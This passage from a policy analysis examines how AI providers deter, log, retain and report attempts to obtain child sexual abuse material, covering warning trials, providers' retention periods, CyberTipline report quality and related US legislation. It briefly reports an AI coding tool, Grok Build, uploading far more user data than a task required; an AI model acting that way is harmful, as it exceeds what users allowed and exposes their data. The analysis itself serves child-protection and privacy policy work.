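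The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information or for Stop It Now's services 1,656 times, roughly once in every 1,700 appearances. They clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times, and the helpline identified 46 people who had contacted it after seeing the chatbot. Although few users responded, referrals from the chatbot made up around a fifth of new visitors to the charity's site.

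The effect on searches looks stronger. Searches for the listed terms fell as a share of all UK searches over the two years. About 82% of the nearly 2.2 million sessions with a warning contained only one warning, which Scanlan and colleagues interpret as a sign that most people stopped. In 5,637 sessions, users showed no sign of being deterred and searched for little else.

The design allows for many other explanations. The researchers had no data from before the warnings began to compare the results with. They also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who saw a warning, opened a private browser window and searched again would look like two people who had each stopped. Some terms that triggered a warning were ambiguous, so a user who did not search again may never have wanted CSAM.

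Turning the chatbot off allowed a cleaner, though imperfect, comparison. About 0.080% of searches triggered a warning in July 2022, when both the warning and the chatbot were running, compared with 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off. The increase was statistically significant but small, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the preceding months.

Many users stayed on the site after a warning and watched lawful pornography instead, which is a good result if the aim is to reduce demand for CSAM. But the researchers could not see whether others had moved to another site or to the dark web.

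### How far the results apply to AI services

The experiments support using warnings on AI services, but they don't show how often those warnings would work. The men in the trials had clicked an advertisement for lawful pornography. Someone who has typed a description of a sexual image of a child has shown much clearer intent and may be harder to deter. But most users of an AI service log in, so a warning that the company knows who they are is more believable there than on an anonymous website. Only a test on an AI service can show which difference matters more.

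Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, lead author of the Pornhub evaluation, helped OpenAI develop its warnings. He also independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, according to Technopolis News. His experience makes him an obvious choice to test how the warnings work in ChatGPT, but a researcher who had no part in designing them should do it.

The trials also did not test the other parts of OpenAI's response, since nobody who saw a warning on GetFit lost a conversation or a day's access to a useful service. A pause could make users take the warning more seriously. It could also persuade them to switch to a competitor that doesn't issue warnings, and OpenAI's figures would then improve without any reduction in attempts overall. Companies in Lantern could check whether the same accounts turn up on other services after a warning.

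The Pornhub results suggest that a warning also helps to separate people who stop from people who carry on. A single ambiguous request may be an accident or a test of the filter. If the same user sees a clear warning that the material is illegal and then explicitly requests it, an innocent explanation is much less likely. A report at that point would give police better evidence of intent than a report after the first request, and police would have far fewer reports to read.

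But persistence is a poor measure of danger to a particular child. A man who is abusing his niece may stop after one warning because he has more to lose, while a teenager who finds the filter funny may try twenty times. A provider should therefore report an attempt at once if it points to a real child, for example through an uploaded photograph, a name or an account of recent contact. An explicit request for a realistic abuse image also justifies a report the first time, once a person has read it in context, because the wording is already evidence of the intent that a warning would otherwise help to establish.

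A warning is the better first response to an ambiguous request, or to a sexual story with no sign of a real child. It reaches the user immediately and offers help, and a mistaken warning does limited harm. The provider can ban a user who keeps asking for such stories, and report one whose later requests turn to images or to a child they know. To do that, it needs a record of the earlier warnings.

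## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

A provider that warns some users before it reports them has to keep a record of whom it has warned. US law sets how long the provider must keep material it has reported, but the provider decides what to log before that and when to delete those logs. These choices affect investigations, because police often ask for records months after an attempt. They also affect every other user, because most of what a log contains has nothing to do with abuse.

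### What a report obliges a provider to keep

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A(h), a completed CyberTipline report counts as a request to preserve the report's contents for one year. The REPORT Act extended this period from 90 days in May 2024. The provider must also preserve other files and data that are "reasonably accessible" and may give context about the reported material or person. For a chatbot, that plausibly means the rest of the conversation, any photograph the user attached and earlier refused requests from the same account. Congress did not define "reasonably accessible", so it's unclear whether a backup copy counts.

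A voluntary report under the "may" clause starts the same one-year retention period as a mandatory one. If the provider only warns the user, that period doesn't start, and the provider keeps the record only as long as its ordinary retention schedule allows.

The provider may keep reported material for more than a year if the purpose is to reduce child exploitation. It must store the material securely and limit employees' access to what preservation requires. Since May 2025 it has also had to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of security practices. The REPORT Act requires contractors that store such images for NCMEC to use end-to-end encryption and undergo an independent audit every year. It does not specifically require either of providers that hold the same images.

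The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* bars most lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from a provider's reporting or preservation "responsibilities". This protection is less certain for storage beyond the required year, because that storage is optional. Fernández (2026), one of xAI's government affairs executives, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that the company preserves reported data for 12 months, the required minimum.

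No federal statute appears to require an AI company to record prompts. Section 2258A expressly does not require monitoring, and it does not mention routine logs. The federal law on stored communications lets police ask a provider to hold records for 90 days, and to renew the request, while they seek a court order, but this covers only records that already exist. A company may therefore delete prompts on a fixed schedule, although destroying a record to obstruct an investigation is a crime.

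### How long the main providers keep conversations

The consumer rules are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and, for Grok, a set of answers from xAI (2025). Businesses that use the models through an API have different terms. These are in the API documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Security* from SpaceXSI (xAI's newer name).

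| Service | Ordinary conversations | Deleted chats and private modes | Content flagged for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires |
| Anthropic, Claude apps | Until the user deletes them | Deleted chats: up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Longer if needed to prevent abuse |
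| xAI, Grok app | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention: nothing except images flagged as potential CSAM | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention: nothing except flagged content and scores | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | No separate period |
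| Google Cloud | Not logged for most models | Customers can apply to opt out of logging | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days |
| SpaceXSI, API | 30 days | Zero retention: nothing | No separate period |

Suppose a provider learns of an attempt 45 days later, perhaps because another company in Lantern has named the account. If it was an ordinary chat in a consumer app, the text is probably still there unless the user deleted it, so the consumer rules preserve evidence against careless users better than against careful ones. OpenAI and xAI would normally have deleted an API request two weeks earlier. Google would keep a Gemini API request for another ten days, and Google Cloud would have the prompt only if its software had found it suspicious at the time.

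Anthropic's two-year period looks much more useful, but it helps only if a classifier flags the conversation before the text expires. If most flags are wrong, as they can be when real attempts are rare, most of the conversations the company keeps for two years belong to people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's published retention periods make no exception for chats that a reviewer has cleared. The classifier score can outlast the text by five years, during which nobody can check whether the score was fair.

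Google keeps some chats for up to three years after human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. These copies may help Google improve its filters, but they would be of little use to police trying to identify the user.

### Zero data retention and who holds the log

Exceptions to zero data retention vary so much that a buyer can't know what the term covers without reading the contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under such an arrangement. Anthropic says it also keeps its safety classifiers' results. OpenAI's exception covers only flagged images. xAI's documentation warns that content deleted under zero retention "can never be recovered or produced".

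OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for meeting any legal duty to moderate and report. A small company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may therefore have the only copy of what its user typed, and may not know it is expected to check it.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit zero retention by announcing, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, that it would keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention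 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Less than three months later, Anthropic changed course. Customers can now choose a system that keeps the log in their own cloud storage, optionally under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose employees investigate, so no one at Anthropic needs to read the traffic. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable 5 and 5.1 models with zero retention. OpenAI's comparable system sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, and also lets the customer decide whether to share the underlying content.

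Anthropic's argument for keeping logs applies to abuse material too, since a user who rewords a request after each refusal is easier to recognise across several exchanges. But the examples of misuse it gives for the new system are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. The arrangement also relies on the customer, so it should work well for a bank that wants to know what an employee did, and badly for a customer that has no one to read the alerts or is itself responsible for the misuse. Providers should therefore check who a customer is before agreeing to leave it with the only copy of the log. OpenAI already requires prior approval for zero retention.

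### The privacy case for deleting sooner

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some describe abuse they have told nobody else about. A log ties these conversations to an account and often to a payment card. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

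Companies also collect more than they need. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 test, xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Companies can find other uses for data once they have it. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years to train its models if the user has agreed, and Google uses chats to develop its products unless the user changes a setting.

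Deleting safety logs sooner mainly benefits people who delete their chats or use temporary ones, and businesses with secrets to protect. Someone whose entire chat history is saved in their account gains little when the provider deletes a second copy after 30 days.

The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, with no fixed maximum, and restricts reuse for a different purpose. Willing reports that regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing their data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates EU law, because a company can lawfully keep a 30-day log if it can show that detecting abuse requires one. Keeping a conversation for two years after a reviewer had cleared it would be much harder to justify.

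EU and US preservation rules can also conflict. The EU's July 2026 regulation on messaging services limits storage to 12 months after the provider identifies suspected abuse, while US law requires the provider to keep the data for a year after it files a report. On the face of it, a messaging company that takes five days to report would have to delete the data under EU law five days before US law allowed it to. The EU limit probably doesn't apply to standalone chatbots, but their providers would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep the data for the full US year.

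### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule for reasons unrelated to child safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence for the newspaper's case.

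The order affected people who thought their conversations were gone. OpenAI had been saving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, and one angry user's post about it drew more than a million views. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not to Enterprise and Edu. It also applied to API customers, except those with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

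OpenAI argued that the order was vastly overbroad and appealed to the district judge. Its obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after more than four months. After that, it still held some data dating from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld her order in January 2026.

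Anyone who can persuade a judge that a log is relevant to a lawsuit can therefore obtain it, even if the company kept it to protect children. Removing names only partly reduces this drawback of logging, because people identify themselves in what they write. The case also supports keeping logs only briefly, since a court order can preserve only what the company still has when the order arrives.

### Ways to log less

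OpenAI and xAI log nearly all ordinary API traffic for about a month. This lets a provider recheck old requests when it learns something new, for instance by running an improved classifier over them. The drawback is that the provider stores everyone's conversations to keep a few. In the earlier hypothetical example, a service would store 100 million requests to preserve 1,000 real attempts.

Google Cloud usually logs only what its classifiers find suspicious. In the same example, that would mean storing about 101,000 requests, roughly one in a thousand, and permanently losing the 50 attempts that the classifier missed. A single flagged prompt can also mislead a reviewer who cannot see the rest of the conversation. A provider can reduce this problem by holding each conversation in temporary memory until it ends and saving all of it if any part is flagged. Google Cloud makes an exception for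 Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, logging all prompts and responses and keeping them for 30 days.

A provider can store even less by keeping a score or a fingerprint instead of the content. A score shows that an account has been flagged repeatedly, but without the user's words, a reviewer can't correct a mistake and police have little to investigate. A fingerprint of an image is more useful because the provider can compare it with NCMEC's lists as they grow, and so recognise a file months after deleting it. A fingerprint of a typed request is much less useful, because an exact one changes completely if the user alters a single word.

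The provider can also separate identity from content. It stores each conversation under a random number and keeps the table that links numbers to accounts in another system, which a reviewer may consult only after confirming an attempt. App developers do something similar when they send a model's provider scrambled user identifiers. OpenAI advises developers to hash email addresses or usernames first, but anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and find the match. SpaceXSI recommends hashing an internal user number instead. Either way, police can identify the user only if the developer still has the key.

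A large consumer service would probably do best to log everything for about 30 days, store identities separately, place a hold on any conversation that a classifier flags, and promptly delete those that a reviewer clears. This approach stores more than logging only flagged conversations would, but it gives the provider a second chance to find what its classifier missed. A service that handles medical or legal work could reasonably choose to log only flagged exchanges and accept that it will have no record of some attempts.

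### Holding illegal images

When an attempt involves an illegal image, the evidence is itself contraband. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, with no general exemption for companies trying to stop abuse. The law provides a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them, or reports them and gives police access, but this doesn't help a service that may find thousands.

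The provider's protection comes mainly from the immunity for reporting and preservation. Its safest course is to isolate a suspected image as soon as software flags it, have a trained person check it promptly, report it and then preserve it under restricted access for the required year. It should then delete the image unless it has a clear child-protection reason to keep it. The law also requires providers to destroy reported images permanently if a law enforcement agency asks. A provider may keep the fingerprint, which is not an image.

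The same steps apply if the provider's own model made the image. The prompt log then contains CSAM that the company produced, and deleting the entry quietly would destroy evidence of an apparent crime.

A company does not knowingly possess abuse images in its logs if no classifier has flagged them and it doesn't know they are there. Once it runs a better classifier over the old data and a person confirms what it found, the company must report the images. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against rescanning old logs, but a company that follows the advice may fail to discover a child who is being abused.

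The immunity also probably does not let a company train a detector on preserved images. The statute allows longer storage for child-protection purposes, but employees may access the images only as far as preservation requires.

### One attempt over 200 days

Suppose a user types an explicit request for abuse material on day 1. The model refuses, but no classifier flags the request. On day 20 the provider runs an improved classifier over whatever it has stored. If it flags the request, a reviewer confirms the flag and the provider reports the user on day 25. Police ask for the records on day 200.

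| Policy | Day 20 | Day 25 | Day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything logged for 30 days | The new classifier finds the request | The report includes the text, and the one-year period starts | Police can seek the request and its preserved context |
| Zero retention | No text to check; perhaps a score from day 1 | Probably no report | At most, whatever the business customer kept |
| Flagged-only logging | No record, because nothing was flagged on day 1 | No report | Nothing |

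Under the 30-day policy, the provider files its report six days before the text would have expired. It must then preserve the material until day 390. Under the pre-2024 rule, its duty would have ended on day 115, long before the police asked. (They would usually need a warrant to obtain the text.)

Six days is a narrow margin. The legal duty to preserve begins only when the provider completes the report, so a reviewer with a two-week backlog would have opened the case on day 34, after the log had been deleted. A provider should therefore suspend deletion and save the surrounding exchanges as soon as a classifier flags a conversation.

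If the original classifier instead flags the request on day 1 and a reviewer first reads it on day 20, flagged-only logging works nearly as well as the full log. Google Cloud could keep the prompt for up to 90 days, which leaves ample time to report it, though the log might not include the model's response or the earlier conversation. Under zero retention, Anthropic could keep the flagged text, while OpenAI would keep a flagged image but not a typed request.

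If the reviewer decides on day 25 to warn the user instead of reporting them, the provider has no duty to preserve the data, and even the full log will be deleted by day 31. If the same person asks again on day 200, the provider can't tell that this is a second attempt. To avoid this, it could keep a small separate record of each confirmed attempt, with the account, the date, the text of the request and the warning given, and delete it after a year if nothing further happens.

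## Writing a report that investigators can use

A provider's logs help police only if police receive the relevant parts, and the provider's first chance to send those parts is the CyberTipline report. US law lets providers decide almost everything that goes in a report. In 2025 Amazon and xAI together filed more than 1.2 million reports, and police could not at first act on the great majority of them.

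### What the law lets a report contain

A provider must give NCMEC its own contact details. The other contents are "at the sole discretion of the provider" under section 2258A(b) of the U.S. Code, which lists what a report may include if the provider has it:

- information about the person's identity, such as an email address, IP address or self-reported name;
- when and how the user sent or received the content, or the provider found it, with a time stamp;
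- the person's location;
- the images and other content related to the incident;
- the complete communication, with any attachments.

The list does not mention prompts, but a prompt fits easily under the last two items.

A nearly empty report therefore satisfies the law. Coffren (2025), who heads the NCMEC division that runs the CyberTipline, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* that companies have no duty to submit "timely, substantive, consistent information". The fines punish a failure to report, so a bare report protects a company as well as a full one and costs less to prepare. NCMEC wants Congress to create incentives for better reports, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy.

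Some discretion over what a report includes makes sense, because a small forum may know nothing about a user beyond a nickname. But it also lets a company that knows a user's location leave it out.

### Who, what, where and when

The user's location matters most at the start, because NCMEC needs it to choose a police force. Grassley (2026), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, called location "especially crucial" in a letter to NCMEC. It usually comes from an IP address, which police can trace to a customer through the internet provider. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so police may also need the port number, which distinguishes their connections, and the exact time, including the time zone. Without the time zone, police can end up at the wrong household.

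In its 2024 guidelines, NCMEC also asks for uploaded files and for information about the apparent offender and the apparent victim. It encourages providers to label files, for example as drawings.

OpenAI proposed a fuller standard in its April 2026 blueprint, organised around four questions:

- **Who:** account identifiers, email addresses and phone numbers, and anything that may identify a victim.
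- **What:** the file, its hash, the prompt, whether AI appears to have made the content, and any sign of imminent harm.
- **Where:** whether the user is in the United States, and any location data the provider can lawfully share.
- **When:** the times of the activity, the detection and the report, and the order of events, including repeated attempts.

The standard suits attempts well because it expressly includes the prompt and the sequence of requests, which are nearly all the evidence there is when the system refuses. But the standard is voluntary and applies only to information that is "available", so a company that deletes its logs quickly can comply and still send very little.

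OpenAI also advises companies to include enough of a conversation to establish its meaning, but to avoid "broad over-collection". This advice is for reports of enticement and trafficking, but it applies equally to prompts, which can mislead out of context. The blueprint also recommends human review before a company files a report.

It advises providers to file one report per user or incident rather than one per file. If a user makes forty requests in an evening, separate reports could look to an investigator like forty cases, and none would show the persistence that makes the user worth investigating. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* describes how Discord, a chat platform, now groups reports into 12-hour batches. Any such system needs an exception for emergencies.

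NCMEC uses "bundle" differently from OpenAI, whose bundles each cover all of one user's files. Since 2024, NCMEC has let large platforms bundle reports about many users when they concern one widespread incident, such as a viral image that thousands of people have shared.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon trains its AI models partly on images and videos from the public web. Before training, it scans these files for known CSAM, removes any matches and reports them through an account named Amazon AI Services. That account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn, and 1,098,047 in 2025.

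NCMEC could not use any of these Amazon reports because they gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had not sent the files or their hashes either.

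Amazon replied that, because of how it sourced the data, it did not have the information an actionable report requires. Its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or any associated user, according to NCMEC's account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Collecting little data usually protects privacy, but these files came from the public web, so recording their addresses would not have exposed any customer's conversation. Reports about training data seldom involve a suspect. They are mainly useful for getting images taken down, and NCMEC needs the web addresses to do that.

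Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that human reviewers had since found 99.60% to be false positives and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 and sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed files, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable.

Hash matching is normally reliable, but perceptual hashes measure how similar two pictures are, and each company decides how close a match must be. Amazon deliberately set what it called an "over-inclusive threshold". According to its 2025 transparency report, Amazon scanned billions of items, so even a million false matches is a small error rate per file. But so few of those items were real CSAM that nearly every match was wrong.

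The loose threshold was sensible for cleaning the data, because an AI developer loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless picture, but it was a bad choice for reporting. Amazon could have deleted everything the loose setting caught and reported only what a stricter setting or a reviewer confirmed. Its reviewers checked the reports only after NCMEC had made more than a million of them available to police.

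The other companies that reported CSAM in training data sent what a senior NCMEC official called "a handful of reports", which gave more detail about where the material came from. Amazon funds NCMEC and holds a seat on its board, so the two organisations could easily have talked. NCMEC said it had told Amazon clearly that the reports were useless, but told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

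### xAI's missing user details

The reports from xAI concerned real users, so the missing details mattered more. The company filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC found that police could not act on more than 90% of them because they contained too little information about the user. NCMEC's staff raised the problem at xAI's headquarters and then took it to X Corp., the related company that runs the social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information.

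Fernández's letter to Grassley gives a more favourable account. The xAI executive wrote that the company received NCMEC's feedback in late 2025, "promptly" arranged a meeting, and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. Reports now include IP addresses, session data and, where available, names, email addresses and phone numbers. The letter doesn't mention that NCMEC had to go to X Corp.

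xAI evidently had the information all along, since the company could add it months later. But a late correction may not make a report usable, because internet providers delete their records of who used an IP address, and by then the suspect may have replaced a phone or the child may have moved. If the 28,255 users account for most of the 135,000 reports, xAI also filed nearly five reports per user, which is duplication that bundling would reduce.

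Even the improved reports apparently lacked important information, the prompts used in image generation. In August 2026 NCMEC listed prompt information among xAI's later additions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

Other AI companies had the same weakness. In its report on 2025, NCMEC named twelve companies that made at least 100 reports and left out the information needed to determine jurisdiction in more than half. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character Technologies (which runs the Character.AI chatbots) and Invoke AI (which makes image-generation software). None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports contained a usable location. Grindr, a dating app, included one in only 4% of its 111,000 reports.

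A company can end up on this list because it was careless or because its service collects very little data. If it lets people use its software without an account, it may not have a user's name to report, but it will normally have seen an IP address, at least briefly. Publishing the companies' names is still fair because users and regulators can then ask which explanation applies.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

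The CyberTipline form has one box for AI, which NCMEC defines as marking a file that the provider believes AI has generated. ROOST's reporting software gives reviewers the same yes-or-no choice. In practice, companies have also ticked the box for old abuse images in training data, for known CSAM that a user uploads with a prompt, and for text-only requests. An investigator can't tell these cases apart unless the provider explains in the free-text field.

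This ambiguity misled the public for six months. In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in half a year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, and none of Amazon's involved an AI-generated image. The mistake spread to other news stories and a press release for a Senate bill, and lasted until Bloomberg's investigation in January 2026. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* summarises that investigation.

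NCMEC added to the confusion. In her December 2025 testimony, Coffren said that AI-related reports were "skyrocketing". She attributed part of the rise to a few AI companies that had begun scanning for known CSAM, but in a footnote she treated the volume they found as evidence that many offenders use AI. Amazon's matches came from the web, not from its users, and nearly all of them were wrong.

Pfefferkorn blamed both Amazon and NCMEC in her January letter. She wrote that Amazon should not have knowingly flooded NCMEC with poor reports, but that NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways. She asked NCMEC to let companies state exactly what part AI played. NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year modernisation to support more detailed reporting. It also argued that companies decide what to submit, that a form is only as good as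 the information they put in it, and that Amazon had chosen to give almost none.

A better form could have prevented the public mistake, though NCMEC is right that it would not have supplied Amazon's missing web addresses. With a "found in training data" option, Amazon could have set its automated system once to apply that label to every report. A useful form would separate training data, uploads, text-only prompts and outputs, and record whether the AI system produced anything.

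Companies also leave the box blank when they should tick it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but companies had marked just over 11,000. The option did not exist before October 2023, which explains only part of the gap. The number of ticked boxes is therefore a poor measure of AI-generated CSAM, and can be too high or too low. NCMEC has since reduced its total of AI-linked reports for 2025 from 1.5 million to more than 400,000. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC how many of the AI-linked reports it had passed to US police concerned enticement, CSAM and trafficking.

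### From the Stanford study to the Senate inquiry

The 2024 Stanford study of the CyberTipline found that police were overwhelmed, but that their main difficulty was deciding which reports to investigate first. Platforms made this harder by often leaving important fields blank, sometimes because they had not assigned engineers to connect their systems properly to NCMEC's form. NCMEC struggled to improve its software quickly, partly because technology companies could pay engineers more. The system has changed since the study.

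Reports were also less likely to be usable in 2022, when NCMEC classed only 49% of them as actionable. In 2025 its referrals outnumbered its informational reports by more than four to one. Bundling probably explains some of the difference, because viral images used to fill the informational category. It explains only part of the fall from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Coffren said about 7 million of the drop had other causes, mainly less reporting by a few platforms and the spread of end-to-end encryption.

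Grassley's inquiry began with the March 2026 letter to NCMEC. In its reply, NCMEC criticised eight companies that together filed 81% of all reports in 2025: Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Grindr, Roblox, Amazon AI Services and xAI. Some complaints were about irrelevant reports rather than incomplete ones. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation and, according to NCMEC, said it had other priorities and could not commit to a date for fixing this. Police judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. Grassley published the findings in April and demanded explanations from all eight companies.

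Most of the companies promised specific changes, though not all accepted the criticism. Several agreed to add port numbers, and Snapchat said it would include evidence of whether a suspect knew the victim's age. Meta (2026) wrote that it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's description of its reporting.

In August NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had "significantly" improved. Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before reporting them, and it includes the files, their names and their source addresses in its reports. TikTok has greatly reduced its irrelevant reports and meets NCMEC's staff every two weeks. These changes suggest that the senator's attention led to improvements that NCMEC's requests had not.

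The inquiry deserves less credit for some of the other changes. xAI had finished resubmitting its reports in January, before Grassley wrote to anyone, and Amazon changed its approach after the Bloomberg story. NCMEC has not published the share of each company's 2026 reports that police can use, so the evidence of improvement is NCMEC's general statement and a list of new fields. The improvements are also voluntary, so any of the eight companies could stop including the new fields next year without breaking the law.

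### The STOP CSAM Act

The STOP CSAM Act, a bill before Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would require providers to say whether software or AI had created or altered a reported image, if that information was "reasonably available". A company that knowingly left this out or gave false information could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000.

The bill does not appear to have become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2025, and in 2026 the End OSEAC Coalition, a group of nearly 40 child-protection and other organisations, was still urging Congress to pass it. In April 2026 the statute still let providers decide what to include in a report.

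Pfefferkorn supports AI labels but opposes this rule. She argues in Techdirt that its wording would cover a real abuse image that someone had only brightened or flipped, so the label would give police very little information. Moderators would have to study disturbing pictures for longer to decide whether they were real. A wrong label could lead an officer to set aside a photograph of a child in danger. Companies afraid of a fine might label everything and add a disclaimer.

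These objections are strong for a social network, which receives pictures from strangers and has to guess how they were made. They are much weaker for an AI company reporting its own model's output, because it knows where the image came from and no moderator needs to inspect it. OpenAI's blueprint also addresses the fear of mistakes by proposing three labels (confirmed or highly likely AI, suspected AI, and unknown), so a reviewer who can't tell can choose "unknown". Congress could require the label from companies whose own systems made the image and leave it optional for others.

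A report of a refused request has to explain what the user asked the system to do. The bill and the three labels would not help much, because there is no generated image to label.

### Two reports of the same attempt

Suppose a man in Ohio uploads a photograph of a clothed girl to an image generator and asks it to sexualise her, and it refuses. He rewords the request twice, and it refuses each time. The table compares two reports the company could file.

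| Field | Usable report | Useless report |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | User tried to sexualise a photograph of a real child; three refusals | "Child pornography", with no description |
| Suspect | Name on the account, email address, phone number and user ID | Internal user ID |
| Child | School badge in the photograph; user calls her his stepdaughter | Nothing |
| File | The photograph, its hash and its original name | Hash only |
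| Prompts | All three, with the messages that identify the girl | Nothing |
| Output | None, because the system refused | Left blank |
| AI | Note explains that the photograph is real and the user wanted AI to alter it | "Generative AI" box ticked, with no note |
| Location | IP address and port number for each request | Nothing |
| Time | Each request, with time zone; time of detection and review | Date of the report |
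| Review | An employee read the exchange and viewed the photograph | Left blank |
| Priority | Urgent, because he may live with the child | Not marked |

With the usable report, NCMEC can trace the IP address to Ohio and alert the task force there. Police can ask the internet provider whose connection it was, and the school badge gives them another way to find the girl. They also know that the picture is real, information they need before deciding how fast to move.

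The useless report doesn't name a country, so NCMEC can't tell which police force to send it to. The hash matches nothing because the photograph is an ordinary one that nobody has reported before. The ticked box misleadingly suggests that the girl may not exist. Yet the company has met any duty it had under section 2258A, and the report will count the same as the other one in its annual total.

The company should also leave out unrelated conversations, such as any the man had with the same chatbot about his taxes or his depression. Police can seek more with a legal demand if the case requires it. Leaving these conversations out protects him if the reviewer has misunderstood something. Such a mistake does more damage in a fuller report, because police receive a name and an address. A provider that makes its reports more detailed but no more accurate could harm more innocent people than Amazon's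 anonymous reports did.

The details are harder to assemble if the man used another company's app. The model's provider may have the photograph and the prompts but only a scrambled identifier for the user, while the app's developer knows his name and IP address. The provider should name the developer in its report and include the identifier, so that police know whom to ask and which user to ask about. It should also ask the developer to preserve the account records and, if the developer is itself a provider under the statute, to file its own report that refers to the first. Otherwise NCMEC may receive only the model provider's report, which lacks the user's name and IP address.

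## Using prompt logs as evidence

The usable report about the man in Ohio gives police three prompts, a photograph and an IP address. The prompts can help police get a warrant to search his home and later help convict him. They are strong evidence of what the user wanted but much weaker evidence of who was typing. US courts disagree about how much of such a report an officer may open without a warrant.

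### What a log can and cannot prove

A prompt log records the request in the user's own words, which is good evidence of the intent that prosecutors must prove in an attempt case. The evidence is stronger if the log shows that the user kept trying after a refusal or warning.

A log can also connect the request to a real child, as the word "stepdaughter" does in the Ohio example. This connection became more important in August 2026, when the Seventh Circuit ruled in the Anderegg prosecution that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated CSAM that depicts no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The evidence in Anderegg did not come from an AI provider's logs, but a log that shows the user wanted a picture of his stepdaughter takes the case outside that ruling.

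A prompt log identifies an account, and an IP address usually leads only to a household. Because families share computers and people steal passwords, police need other evidence of who was typing, such as a phone still logged in to the account or a detail in the conversation that only one person would know.

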